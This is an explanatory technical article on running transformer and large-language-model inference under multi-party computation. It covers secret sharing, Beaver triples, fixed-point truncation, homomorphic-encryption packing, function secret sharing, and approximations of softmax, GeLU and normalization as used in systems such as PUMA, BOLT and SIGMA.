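# Secure inference of transformers and large language models with multi-party computation

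## What secure inference hides, and how computing on secret shares works

Secure inference runs a neural network so that the model's owner does not see the user's input and the user does not see the model's weights. A client might hold a medical note or a contract that it wants summarized. A provider holds the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and treats them as a trade secret. Ordinarily, as Dong, Lu and colleagues point out in *PUMA* (2023), either users reveal their prompts to the provider or the provider releases its weights to the users. Multi-party computation (MPC), a branch of cryptography that dates from the 1980s, avoids this choice. The parties exchange messages that look random, and the client gets the output without either side seeing the other's secret. An outside evaluator can use the same method to test a closed model with secret questions, an application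 that Rajore, Chandran and colleagues built in *TRUCE* (2024).

This kind of privacy takes extra time and network traffic because two parties must calculate with numbers that neither of them knows.

### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

The basic tool is additive secret sharing. All numbers are integers modulo a fixed Q, so counting returns to 0 after Q − 1. Mathematicians call this number system a ring. Real systems use a large Q such as 2^64, but Q = 16 is enough to show the principle.

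Suppose the client's secret is x = 5. The client draws a random number from 0 to 15, say 9, and gives it to the first party. It gives the second party 12, because 9 + 12 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. These two numbers are the secret shares of x. A party that holds only the 9 learns nothing about x, because the other share could be any number from 0 to 15, and each would give a different x. The provider splits its secret, y = 3, into 14 and 5 in the same way.

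Addition needs no communication. The first party adds its two shares (9 + 14 = 23, which is 7 modulo 16), and the second does the same (12 + 5 = 17, which is 1 modulo 16). The results, 7 and 1, are shares of 8, the correct sum.

Multiplication is harder because the product of two shared numbers x and y contains cross terms, each party's share of x times the other's share of y, and no party holds both factors of a cross term. A common solution is the Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, all of which the parties hold only as shares. The triple does not depend on the inputs, so the parties can obtain it in an offline phase, before anyone knows the prompt. It can come from a dealer, a trusted helper that distributes random material and never sees the inputs, or from a separate protocol between the parties. In the online phase, once the inputs exist,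 the parties use up the triple to multiply. The table shows one multiplication with a = 2, b = 7 and c = 14.

| Value | First party's share | Second party's share | Sum modulo 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| y | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| a | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| b | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| c | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| d = x − a | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| e = y − b | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| xy | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Each party first subtracts its own shares to get shares of d and e. The two then send each other these shares, so that both know d = 3 and e = 12. Opening these values gives nothing away, because a and b are random and unknown: for every possible x there is exactly one a that would have produced d = 3. The rest follows from ordinary algebra:

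xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de

Since d and e are now public, each party can multiply its shares of b and a by them on its own, and one party adds the term de. The first party gets 3 + 30 + 132 + 36 = 201, which is 9 modulo 16, and the second gets 11 + 39 + 84 = 134, which is 6. On the hidden values, the formula gives 14 + 21 + 24 + 36 = 95, which is 15 modulo 16, the correct result for 5 × 3.

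The parties can safely use each triple only once. If they masked a second number x′ with the same a, they could subtract the two opened values and learn x − x′.

The recipe is still current, and *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula. It also works for matrices. In *CrypTen* (2021), a software framework for machine learning on secret shares, the parties mask two whole matrices with random ones and open both differences at once. A matrix multiplication of any size therefore takes one round, meaning one exchange of messages in which the parties must wait for each other.

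### Fractions, and why products need truncation

Neural networks compute with fractions, but a ring contains only integers. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each real number by 2^F and rounds the result, so that the last F bits hold the fractional part. With F = 4, the number 1.5 becomes 24 and 2.25 becomes 36.

Their product is 864, or 3.375 × 256. The true product is 3.375, so the result has eight fractional bits instead of four. Dropping the extra four bits (dividing by 16) gives 54, which correctly represents 3.375. This step is called truncation. Without it, the numbers soon outgrow the ring, because multiplying an m-bit number by an n-bit number can give a result of m + n bits, as Yubeaton, Mo and colleagues explain in *TruncFormer* (2024). With 16 fractional bits, the fractional part alone of a product of four numbers would fill a 64-bit ring.

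Parties can't reliably truncate a shared number by each dividing their own share. The shares usually add up to the secret plus the ring size Q, and division shrinks that extra Q, so reducing modulo Q no longer removes it. For example, 4 can be shared modulo 16 as 9 and 11. Halving each share and rounding down gives 4 and 5, which add up to 9 instead of 2. If the parties read their shares as signed integers, the error becomes rare when the secret x is small compared with Q. *CrypTen* gives its probability as x/Q for two parties, and many two-party systems accept it. Failures are much more frequent with more parties, so *CrypTen* adds a correction that requires an extra round of communication.

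Exact truncation avoids the error but is slower. Yubeaton and colleagues estimated that with garbled circuits, a protocol that evaluates a function bit by bit under encryption, truncation would take more than 90% of the time for a seven-billion-parameter model. They proposed truncating only where a number might overflow. Systems have generally not adopted this proposal. For example, *EncFormer* (2026) still builds a truncation into its secure multiplication.

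### The two kinds of work in a transformer layer

A transformer, the type of network behind BERT, GPT and LLaMA, turns text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). It then passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers, each with two main blocks.

The first block is attention, which lets every token use information from the others. It multiplies the input by three weight matrices to get a query matrix Q, a key matrix K and a value matrix V, and computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query vector. Softmax turns each row of scores in QKᵀ/√d into positive weights that add up to one by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials in that row. The second is the feed-forward block, which consists of two matrix multiplications with a smooth function between them, GeLU in BERT and SiLU in LLaMA. Normalization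 steps around the blocks subtract the mean from each vector and divide by its standard deviation.

The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts a transformer's operations for cryptographic purposes into matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions, which are softmax, GeLU or SiLU, and normalization. Matrix multiplications take most of the computing time in plaintext (unprotected) inference, but the nonlinear functions usually dominate on secret shares, because shares directly support only addition and multiplication and everything else has to be built from these.

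Comparison is difficult because checking whether a hidden number is negative requires its top bit, which neither party can read off its own share. The number 3 from the example has the shares 14 and 5, in binary 1110 and 0101. The shares' top bits are 1 and 0, but the top bit of 3 (0011) is 0 because adding the lower bits produces a carry. The parties must therefore work out the carries jointly, on shares of single bits. Each logical AND that depends on an earlier one needs another round. By the round counts in *CrypTen*, two parties with 64-bit numbers need six rounds to convert a number into shared bits and one more to convert the answer back.

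These rounds add up in a softmax, which normally finds the largest score in each row before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers in a safe range. Finding the largest of 128 scores by pairwise elimination takes seven comparisons in sequence, or about fifty rounds before the first exponential. The exponential is then computed by repeated squaring, and the division by repeatedly improving a guess, where each step needs the previous result. The parties also cannot save work by branching. If a function has different formulas for small and large inputs, skipping one would reveal which kind of input it was, so the parties compute both and select the right result with a hidden 0 or 1.

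The comparison method greatly affects how many rounds and megabytes an inference takes, even in a much smaller network. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) concerns a model that needs about 435,000 comparisons per sample when all its inputs and weights are secret. With bit-based comparison, one inference takes 1,727 rounds and 481 MB. Function secret sharing (FSS) splits a function into two keys whose outputs on the same public input add up to the function's value. With FSS, the same inference takes 90 rounds and 41.5 MB.

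### What determines the running time

A simple sum gives a rough estimate of how long a secure inference takes:

time ≈ computation + rounds × network delay + bytes ÷ bandwidth

Xue and colleagues use this sum as their performance model, and *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the latency of private text generation into the same parts. Xue and colleagues count a full round trip for each round, while Li, Guan and colleagues count a one-way delay, which matters when comparing round counts.

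The largest term depends on the network. On a fast local network with a delay of 0.05 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 1 GB per second, a protocol with 1,000 rounds and 1 GB of traffic spends 0.05 seconds waiting and one second transmitting. On a long-distance link with a delay of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 70 MB per second, the same protocol spends 70 seconds waiting and 14 transmitting. A longer prompt adds computation and traffic but keeps the number of rounds roughly the same.

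The sum covers only the online phase. Triples and other prepared material also take time to produce and send, and published figures do not always include that time. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that 42 reported end-to-end figures, while 11 reported figures for the online phase only.

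### What the guarantee covers

Cryptographers define security by comparison with an imaginary intermediary whom everyone trusts. The intermediary takes the prompt and the weights, runs the model in private and gives the client the output. A protocol is secure if nobody learns more from taking part in it than they would from dealing with this intermediary. Whether a protocol meets this standard depends on what we assume about the parties.

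Most systems assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn secrets from what they see. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 make this assumption, four protect against malicious parties, who may deviate from the protocol in any way, and three are unclear. If the second party in the worked example had announced 6 instead of 5 as its share of d, both parties would have continued with d = 4 and arrived at 2 instead of 15, and the protocol would not have detected the error. Xue and colleagues list such tampering among the attacks a compromised server could carry out, and note that it can leak secrets as well as falsify results, because an attacker may learn something from whether the computation fails. Attaching check values to the shares defends against this. Xue and colleagues estimate that for BERT-Base, a small text model, this defence increases the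 material a dealer has to send for each query from 17.1 to 37.6 GB.

Systems with a dealer or a third computing party also assume that the parties are non-colluding, meaning that they do not pool what they know. In the example, the dealer knows a = 2 and both computing parties know d = 3, so if the dealer and the provider colluded, they could add the two numbers and recover the client's secret, 5. Adding a dealer or third party makes a protocol faster, but the client must then trust the parties not to collude, which a pure two-party protocol does not require.

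Some information stays visible even when every party follows the protocol. The parties have to agree on which operations to run, so the model's architecture is normally public and only the weights are secret. The input's length is usually visible too, and Das and colleagues list batch size, the number of tokens and traffic volume as other possible leaks. Such details can matter. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, cite an attack on ordinary AI services that reads encrypted responses from packet lengths.

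The protocol by itself also does not show that the provider entered the weights it advertised. Even a protocol that is secure against malicious parties generally lets a party choose its own input, unless the protocol ties that input to an earlier commitment. This is a serious gap for an evaluator who wants to test the model that customers use.

Finally, the output can reveal private information. Anyone who receives a summary learns a good deal about the original text. A client who sends many queries may be able to use the answers to reconstruct part of the weights or recover some of the training data. Zhou and colleagues describe both kinds of attack on ordinary services, and hiding the computation does not stop them because the client still receives the answers. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA cannot defend against attacks based on inference results. They do not cover countermeasures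 such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what results reveal.

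## Matrix multiplication with two parties, three parties or a dealer

A client and a model provider can compute a transformer's matrix multiplications by themselves or with a dealer's help, or they can delegate them to three servers. The choice determines what data the parties send over the network and whom the client has to trust.

### Client and server with homomorphic encryption

If only the client and the server take part, the server can use its weights in plain form. Only the activations, the numbers passed between layers, need hiding, so the two parties hold them as additive shares. The server can multiply its own share by the weights locally. For the client's share, it uses homomorphic encryption (HE), which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

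Suppose the hidden activation is 5 modulo 16, split into 9 for the client and 12 for the server, and the weight is 3. One multiplication takes four steps:

1. The client encrypts 9 with its own key and sends the ciphertext to the server.
2. The server multiplies the ciphertext by 3, subtracts a random mask, say 6, and sends the result back, still encrypted.
3. The client decrypts it and gets 27 − 6 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16.
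4. The server multiplies its own share by the weight and adds the mask. It gets 36 + 6 = 42, which is 10 modulo 16.

The new shares, 5 and 10, add up to the correct product, 15. The server received only a ciphertext that it could not decrypt, and the mask hid the product from the client.

*Iron* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to transformers. Attention also multiplies two hidden matrices, the queries and the keys. To multiply them, each party multiplies its own shares of the two matrices locally, and the parties run the encrypted exchange once for each of the two cross terms.

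The main bottleneck is the size of the ciphertexts. Each one encrypts a polynomial with thousands of coefficients and takes just as long to send when only a few of them carry data. Efficient systems therefore pack many numbers into one ciphertext. Hao and colleagues do this by computing inner products through polynomial multiplication. To multiply the row (1, 2) by the column (5, 6), they write the row in reverse as 2 + x and the column as 5 + 6x. The product is 10 + 17x + 6x², and its middle coefficient, 17, equals 1 × 5 + 2 × 6. If the exponents are spaced suitably, one polynomial product yields every entry of a small matrix product. The parties split larger matrices into blocks.

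Cheetah, the most efficient earlier system, used a separate ciphertext for each row. Packing several rows together reduces traffic by a factor of about √m for a result with m rows, or about 11 for an input of 128 tokens. In a test by Hao and colleagues with a 128 × 768 matrix and a 768 × 768 weight matrix, traffic fell by a factor of nearly nine and the time fell from 6.1 to 1.7 seconds.

This packing still leaves many coefficients empty. *BOLT* (Pang, Zhu et al., 2024) fills them by treating each column of the result as a weighted sum of the input's columns, which lets the client pack whole columns end to end. With 128 tokens, 64 columns exactly fill a ciphertext with 8,192 slots, so an input of 768 columns takes 12 ciphertexts and a result of 64 columns takes one. Iron's packing needs 56 ciphertexts for the same product.

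However, the server must shift columns within a ciphertext before it can add them. These shifts, known as rotations, are slow, and Iron's method needs none. A direct version of BOLT's method needs 756 rotations for this product. BOLT reduces the number to 43 by adding partial results first and then rotating the sums. It must also convert between its encoding, which works modulo a prime, and the shares, which are modulo a power of two. This conversion takes 2–9% of the total running time.

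*BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang et al., 2025) avoids the conversion by keeping polynomials like Iron's and compressing the server's reply. Most coefficients in such a reply are by-products that the client doesn't need. The server can't read them, but it knows their positions and can flip the sign of every coefficient in an odd position without decrypting anything. If it does this to 3 + 8x + 5x² + 2x³ and adds the result to the original, the odd positions cancel and 6 + 10x² remains. Repeating the step clears more positions, and multiplying by a constant corrects the doubling. The server can then interleave several of the resulting polynomials in one ciphertext. An older compression method achieves the same size but takes 7.1 seconds for the multiplication in the table below, compared with 0.5 seconds for BumbleBee.

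The table shows the traffic for multiplying a 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 weight matrix, a step that occurs in every layer of BERT-Base.

| Method | Traffic | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 134.4 MB | Hao and colleagues |
| Iron | 15.5 MB | Hao and colleagues |
| Iron-style packing | 30.2 MB | Lu and colleagues |
| Iron, reimplemented | 47.7 MB | Pang and colleagues |
| BOLT | 4.5 MB | Pang and colleagues |
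| BumbleBee | 5.0 MB | Lu and colleagues |

The three figures for Iron's packing differ by a factor of three, probably because each group used different number sizes and encryption parameters. So BOLT and BumbleBee improve on Iron by a factor of three to ten on this step, and differ little from each other.

Pang and colleagues report much larger savings, of 498 and 686 times, for the two attention steps that include products of hidden matrices. They multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which requires larger encryption parameters but far fewer exchanges. However, their version of Iron handles these products with secret sharing instead of HE, and the two steps make up more than 40% of its traffic per layer. In the breakdown by Hao and colleagues, all matrix multiplications account for only 12–13%. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although Pang and colleagues say they confirmed their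 implementation of Iron and its performance with Iron's developers.

*Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has the server send encrypted weights to the client, so the client no longer has to send an encrypted input. Since the weights stay the same from query to query, the server encrypts and sends them only once, and the client stores them on disk. For each query, the client multiplies its share by the encrypted weights, subtracts a random mask and sends the result to the server for decryption. The matrix multiplications run 2.9 to 12.5 times as fast as BumbleBee's. The client needs a powerful machine, but two-party systems generally assume this anyway, and typical tests give the client 64 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory.

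### Three servers with replicated shares

Three computing parties can multiply without HE. In PUMA, a system by Dong and colleagues, the client and the model owner send shares of their secrets to three parties, P0, P1 and P2, and can act as two of these parties themselves. They split each secret x into three random numbers, x0, x1 and x2, that add up to x, and send two of them to each party. A single party lacks one share and so learns nothing about x, but any two parties together hold all three.

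This overlap makes multiplication easy. The product (x0 + x1 + x2)(y0 + y1 + y2) has nine terms, and for every term at least one party holds both factors. Party Pi computes three of them on its own:

z_i = x_i (y_i + y_(i+1)) + x_(i+1) y_i

The index after 2 is 0. The table multiplies x = 5 by y = 3, again modulo 16.

| Party | Shares of x | Shares of y | z | Mask | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
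| P0 | 9, 4 | 14, 2 | 8 | 5 | 13 to P2 |
| P1 | 4, 8 | 2, 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 to P0 |
| P2 | 8, 9 | 3, 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 to P1 |

The three values of z add up to 15, but each party now has only one share of the product and needs two for the next multiplication. In the resharing step, each party therefore adds a mask to its z and sends the sum to a neighbour. The masks add up to zero modulo 16, so they don't change the result, and the parties can prepare them in advance. Afterwards P0 holds 13 and 11, P1 holds 11 and 7, and P2 holds 7 and 13. Without the masks, P2 would receive 8. It already knows two of the four shares used to compute that value, 9 and 14, so it would learn something about the other two.

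To multiply matrices, each party adds up all the products for each entry of the result before it sends anything, so the traffic depends on the size of the result, not the weights. The 128 × 768 result in the earlier example has 98,304 entries, so each party sends about 0.8 MB of 64-bit numbers, plus whatever truncation requires. With Beaver triples, each party would send its shares of both masked matrices, about 5.5 MB. The relative difference grows when a model generates one token at a time, because the result is then a single row of 768 numbers, or 6 KB, while the weight matrix stays the same size.

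PUMA is secure as long as all three parties follow the protocol and at most one of them tries to learn secrets. The client must trust that no two parties pool their shares, so PUMA would offer no protection if the same operator ran two of the servers.

### Two parties and a dealer

A dealer supplies the Beaver triples in CrypTen and in MPCFormer (2023), a transformer system built on CrypTen. Triples make matrix products efficient, but comparisons still need many rounds. *Sigma* (2024), by Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, reduces these rounds by having the dealer also supply keys for function secret sharing (FSS).

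Their protocol, SIGMA, replaces secret shares with masked values that both parties can see. It works as follows:

1. Before the inference, the dealer draws a random mask r for every value in the computation and prepares keys that depend on these masks. The owner of an input learns the mask for that input.
2. The client adds the mask to its input and sends the sum to the server. If the input is 5 and the mask is 13, both parties see 18, which is 2 modulo 16.
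3. Each party applies its key to the number 2. The two outputs are shares of the next value plus that value's own mask.
4. The parties exchange these shares, and both now see the next masked value. At the end, the client subtracts the last mask, which only it knows.

For a product, both parties see x̂ = x + r and ŷ = y + s, and the dealer has given them shares of r, s and rs. Each party can then compute its share of the product locally:

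xy = x̂ŷ − x̂s − rŷ + rs

The parties communicate only to reveal the masked result, so the online traffic of a matrix multiplication grows with the size of the result, as in PUMA.

Nonlinear steps need more elaborate keys. The dealer could list a function's value for every possible masked input and split each entry into two shares. This works for 16 entries, but the list would be far too long for SIGMA's numbers, which have around 50 bits. FSS keys compress the list. They are built on the distributed point function, a shared list with a 1 at one secret position and 0 everywhere else. Each key contains a random seed and a correction for each bit of the input. To evaluate its key, a party expands the seed down a binary tree, turning left or right according to the bits of the masked value. Once this path diverges from the path to the secret position, the corrections make both parties' states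 identical, so their outputs cancel. The key's length therefore grows with the number of bits instead of the number of entries. SIGMA builds its comparisons from distributed point functions.

Every query needs a full set of new keys because, as with Beaver triples, reusing a mask would reveal the difference between two hidden values. The dealer knows every mask, so it must not collude with either party. The parties can generate keys without a dealer, but according to Xue and colleagues this takes a round of communication for each level of the tree.

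### Secure and insecure truncation

In CrypTen's truncation, each of two parties divides its own share, which adds very little overhead. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is insecure, citing another group's proof that it does not meet the standard security definition. The rounding depends on the random shares. For example, if the parties halve 6 by halving their shares and rounding down, they get 3 if the shares are 2 and 4, but 2 if both shares are 3. The result therefore carries information about the shares that a trusted intermediary's answer would not.

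SIGMA instead truncates the masked value and then corrects the result. Take x = 5 and r = 13 again, so that both parties see 2, and suppose they want to drop one bit. Half of 2 is 1, and half of 13, rounded down, is 6. The dealer has supplied shares of that 6. The difference is 1 − 6 = −5, which needs two corrections:

- Adding the mask took the value past 16, so the parties add half of 16, which gives 3.
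- The dropped bit of 2 is 0 and the dropped bit of 13 is 1, so the subtraction should have borrowed 1. Taking this off gives 2, which is half of 5 rounded down.

The first correction is easy to compute if the hidden number is known to be small enough. The sum has then wrapped around exactly when the top bit of the mask is 1 and the top bit of the visible value is 0, and the dealer can prepare for this. The borrow requires a comparison, but only of the bits to be dropped, usually 12. When the hidden numbers are small enough, the protocol takes one round and two bits of traffic per value. With 64-bit numbers, its keys are 17.5 times smaller than those of the earlier exact FSS-based method. It is still less efficient than CrypTen's version, but SIGMA as a whole runs more than ten times as fast as CrypTen because it handles the nonlinear functions much more efficiently.

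### Dishonest parties, trusted chips and shuffled values

All the transformer systems described so far assume that the parties follow the protocol. In the HE exchange, a malicious server could multiply by different weights, and a malicious client could encrypt something other than its share. In PUMA, a server could add an error to its z before resharing. Two parties hold each share, but comparing their copies would not expose the error, because the cheating server can store the same wrong number it sent. A dishonest dealer could hand out keys for the wrong function.

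Message authentication codes (MACs), which are secret check values, are a common defence against malicious parties, but few transformer systems include them. Along with shares of x, the parties hold shares of the check value Δx, where Δ is a number that neither party knows. To change x by 1 undetected, a party must also change the check value by Δ, which it can only guess. If the check fails, the parties stop. This protects the result and the secrets, but a cheater can still halt the computation.

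*ARIANN* (2020), an early FSS system for neural networks, was secure only against semi-honest parties, but the paper noted that MACs could extend its security to malicious ones. SHARK (2025) provides malicious security for inference with FSS. According to Xue and colleagues, it still needs an external dealer to supply the keys, now with check values attached, so the client must trust the dealer.

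Two recent hardware proposals try to avoid using an outside dealer. The distributed function accelerator (DFA) is a small protected module next to the GPU in each server. The two modules verify each other, agree on a secret key and generate the FSS keys locally. KORD also uses pairs of chips that verify each other, but it generates the keys with a protocol that has no dealer at all.

DFA protects only against semi-honest parties. The modules can prove which code they run, but not that the GPU beside them computed the right product. Someone who controls a server's operating system could alter shares, replay old masks or swap data after a check. In October 2026 Xue and colleagues proposed VIGOR-DFA, which releases no output until its checks succeed. It adds three check values to every number, so each party stores 32 bytes per number. It also computes modulo a prime, because its limit on undetected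 cheating doesn't hold modulo 2^64. Xue and colleagues estimate from a performance model that a BERT-Base inference on a local network takes 2.7 times as long as with DFA.

This speed requires a different kind of trust, because the client has to rely on the hardware. VIGOR-DFA's modules have access to the inputs, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that FSS therefore adds no formal confidentiality over computing the function directly inside the module. The security proof also excludes physical attacks.

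Other schemes gain speed by exposing intermediate values. THE-X (2022) uses HE for the matrix multiplications but, as Hao and colleagues point out, reveals the inputs of every nonlinear layer to the client. A client that sees what enters and leaves a matrix multiplication can work out the weights after enough queries. Shuffling schemes let a server compute on unencrypted values in a secret order, which hides their positions but not the values themselves. Split schemes run some layers on the client's machine and send the resulting activations to the server. Das and colleagues cite a recent attack that recovered weights despite shuffling and another that reconstructed inputs from a split model's activations.

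## Softmax, GeLU and normalization on secret shares

After a matrix multiplication, the parties hold shares of the product and must apply a nonlinear function to it. Transformers use these:

- GeLU(x) = (x/2)(1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is the error function from statistics
- SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x))
- softmax(x)_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)
- LayerNorm(x)_i = γ(x_i − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector x, and γ and β are trained numbers

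LLaMA uses a simpler normalization, RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root of the average square.

Softmax, GeLU and normalization need exponentials, divisions or square roots, and the parties have to evaluate these functions many times. Gupta and colleagues count about 4.7 million GeLUs, 18,432 softmax rows and 3,072 inverse square roots in one pass of 128 tokens through BERT-Base. For Llama2-7B, they count 45 million SiLUs, 131,072 softmax rows and 8,192 inverse square roots. Systems therefore use approximations, which differ in how much accuracy they lose and how much retraining or communication they need.

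### Simpler functions and retraining

MPCFormer (2023) puts quadratics in place of GeLU and of the exponential in softmax:

GeLU(x) ≈ 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5

softmax(x)_i ≈ (x_i + c)² / Σ_j (x_j + c)²

Here c is a constant. The first formula takes one multiplication of hidden numbers and no comparison. The second still needs a division, but no exponential and no search for the largest score.

The quadratics fit the original functions badly. The one for GeLU gives 0.875 at x = 1, close to the true 0.841, but 1.5 at x = −4, where the true value is almost 0. The softmax replacement with c = 5 turns the scores (2, 1, 0) into the weights 0.445, 0.327 and 0.227 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so attention spreads much more evenly over the tokens. MPCFormer makes up for this with distillation, which trains the modified model to reproduce what the original computes. The distilled model reaches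 97% of BERT-Base's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

The quadratics did much worse in a model that writes code. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested them in a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the HumanEval programming benchmark. After fine-tuning, the unmodified model solved 61% of the problems. With the quadratic activation it solved 31.7%, and with the quadratic softmax the training diverged and it solved none. Dacheng Li, the first author of MPCFormer, co-led this work, so careless implementation by a rival group is an unlikely explanation for the result.

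ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, was a better substitute. It matched the original 61% when used as the activation and reached 59.8% when it replaced the exponential in softmax. Only the softmax change saved much, roughly halving the time and traffic needed to process a prompt.

According to Dong and colleagues, MPCFormer has no secure LayerNorm and used BatchNorm to simulate its cost. BatchNorm uses means and variances fixed during training, so unlike LayerNorm, it needs no square root of a secret-shared number at inference. This makes MPCFormer's published costs too low for a standard BERT. In CrypTen, the framework under MPCFormer, LayerNorm takes about a fifth of the running time for BERT-Base. When Dong and colleagues made the same swap in an unprotected BERT-Base, its score on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, fell from 0.616 to −0.020,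 where 0 is no better than guessing. They mention no retraining after the swap, so a transformer trained with BatchNorm from the start might do better.

Rathee and colleagues also built Marill, which fine-tunes a public model so that fewer operations need protection. For example, it can leave the lower layers unchanged so the client can run them on its own machine, and merge attention heads to reduce the number of softmax rows. Marill makes inference 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast and typically keeps more than 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, but it helps only providers whose model starts from public weights.

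### Polynomials fitted piece by piece

PUMA runs trained models as they are, because its approximations stay close to the original functions. For an input x, GeLU is almost 0 when x is very negative and almost x when x is large and positive, so only the range in between needs a polynomial.

| Input | PUMA's GeLU |
|---|---|
| Below −4 | 0 |
| −4 to −1.95 | −0.0110x³ − 0.1181x² − 0.4223x − 0.5054 |
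| −1.95 to 3 | 0.0018x⁶ − 0.0377x⁴ + 0.3603x² + 0.5x + 0.0085 |
| Above 3 | x |

At x = 1, the third row gives 0.0018 − 0.0377 + 0.3603 + 0.5 + 0.0085, or about 0.833, compared with the true value of 0.841. The largest error anywhere is 0.014, and the average error is below 0.002.

Since the parties can't see which row applies, they compare x with −4, −1.95 and 3, evaluate both polynomials and select the right value. The polynomials share powers of x, so four multiplications produce all the powers needed. Some of these run in parallel, so the four take three sequential steps.

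BOLT approximates GeLU with a polynomial of degree four. GeLU(x) is x/2 plus an even function, so Pang and colleagues fit only the even function, using a polynomial in |x| for |x| up to 2.7 and ReLU beyond that. Because the coefficients are public, they can rearrange the polynomial in advance so that it takes two multiplications of secret-shared values instead of three. The average error for inputs between −5 and 5 is about 0.001. Iron computed GeLU through the hyperbolic tangent, which took more than half of its running time.

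For softmax, PUMA first subtracts the largest score in the row from every score. This doesn't change the result, because it divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number. It does ensure that every exponential lies between 0 and 1, so nothing overflows. PUMA then approximates the exponential as follows:

e^x ≈ (1 + x/32)^32

Since 32 is 2^5, this takes five squarings. The formula fails for very negative inputs. At x = −64 it gives (−1)^32 = 1, so a score that should get no weight would get as much as the largest one. PUMA therefore sets the result to 0 whenever x is below −14, where e^x is too small to represent with 18 fractional bits.

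The table shows the calculation for the scores (2, 1, 0).

| Score | Minus the maximum | (1 + x/32)^32 | PUMA's weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.672 | 0.665 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.362 | 0.243 | 0.245 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.127 | 0.085 | 0.090 |

The parties divide each exponential by the sum, 1.489, to get the weights. Division is slow on shares, so PUMA computes the reciprocal of the sum once per row and multiplies every exponential by it. For a row of 128 scores, this replaces 128 divisions with one reciprocal and 128 multiplications.

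A common way to find a reciprocal 1/z is Newton's method, which replaces a guess y with y(2 − zy). For z = 1.489 and a first guess of 0.5, it gives 0.628, then 0.669, then 0.672, which is correct to three decimal places. Each step takes two multiplications in sequence.

For LayerNorm, CrypTen computes a square root, then its reciprocal, then a product. PUMA computes the inverse square root directly and multiplies the whole vector by it. Computing the inverse square root this way takes about as much work as computing the square root alone.

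These errors barely affect the models' answers. Dong and colleagues ran three BERT-type models on three GLUE tasks, and no score under PUMA differed from the plaintext score by more than 0.011. On CoLA, BERT-Base scored 0.613 with PUMA and 0.616 in plaintext. For three GPT-2 models, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.02.

Li and colleagues object that piecewise polynomials like PUMA's need high degrees and many fractional bits to stay accurate, which increases the amount of communication and the number of rounds.

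### Values from small tables

SIGMA looks function values up in tables. Everyone can see the table, but neither party may learn which entry they are reading.

Suppose the table is (10, 20, 30, 40) and the hidden index is 2, counting from 0. The dealer has masked the index with 3, so both parties see 2 + 3 = 5, which is 1 modulo 4. The dealer has also given them keys for a distributed point function, the shared list with a single 1, which is in position 3 here. Both parties rearrange the table so that position j holds entry 1 − j modulo 4, which gives (20, 10, 40, 30). Each party then multiplies the rearranged table, entry by entry, by its share of the list and adds the products. The two sums are shares of 30, the correct entry. SIGMA needs one more short exchange because its lists consist of shared bits.

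The parties have to go through the whole table, so the work grows with its size. A table with an entry for every possible input would be far too long, so Gupta and colleagues shrink the table in a different way for each function.

For GeLU, the lookup table stores only the difference between ReLU and GeLU. With 12 fractional bits, this difference is 0 outside the interval from −4 to 4. It is also the same for x and −x, so the table can be indexed by |x|. Keeping six fractional bits of |x| is precise enough, so the table needs 4 × 64 = 256 entries. At x = 1, the table holds 0.158, which gives a GeLU of ReLU(1) − 0.158 = 0.842, compared with the true 0.841. SiLU approaches ReLU more slowly, so its table covers −16 to 16 and has 1,024 entries.

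For the exponential, SIGMA also subtracts the maximum, and it treats the exponential of anything more than 16 below the maximum as 0. The remaining inputs have 16 bits, so a single lookup table would still need 65,536 entries. SIGMA instead splits the input into its upper and lower eight bits, looks up each half in a table of 256 entries, and multiplies the results. For example, it computes e^(−1.03) by multiplying e^(−1) and e^(−0.03). This takes about a hundredth of the computation of the single table.

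The reciprocal in softmax is manageable because the sum of the exponentials is between 1 and the length of the row. SIGMA keeps six fractional bits of the sum, so the lookup table for a row of 128 scores has 16,384 entries. This rounding changes the reciprocal by less than 2% when the sum is at least 1, but it would turn a number like 0.01 into 0, which has no reciprocal. For the scores (2, 1, 0), SIGMA gives 0.667, 0.245 and 0.090, which are slightly closer to the true weights than PUMA's.

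Normalization has no such limits on its input, because the variance of a vector can be tiny or huge. SIGMA therefore converts the variance to a 13-bit floating-point number, with six bits for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. These bits select one of 8,192 entries in a table of inverse square roots. For example, a variance of 5,000 becomes 2^12 × (1 + 28/128) = 4,992, which changes the inverse square root by less than 0.1%.

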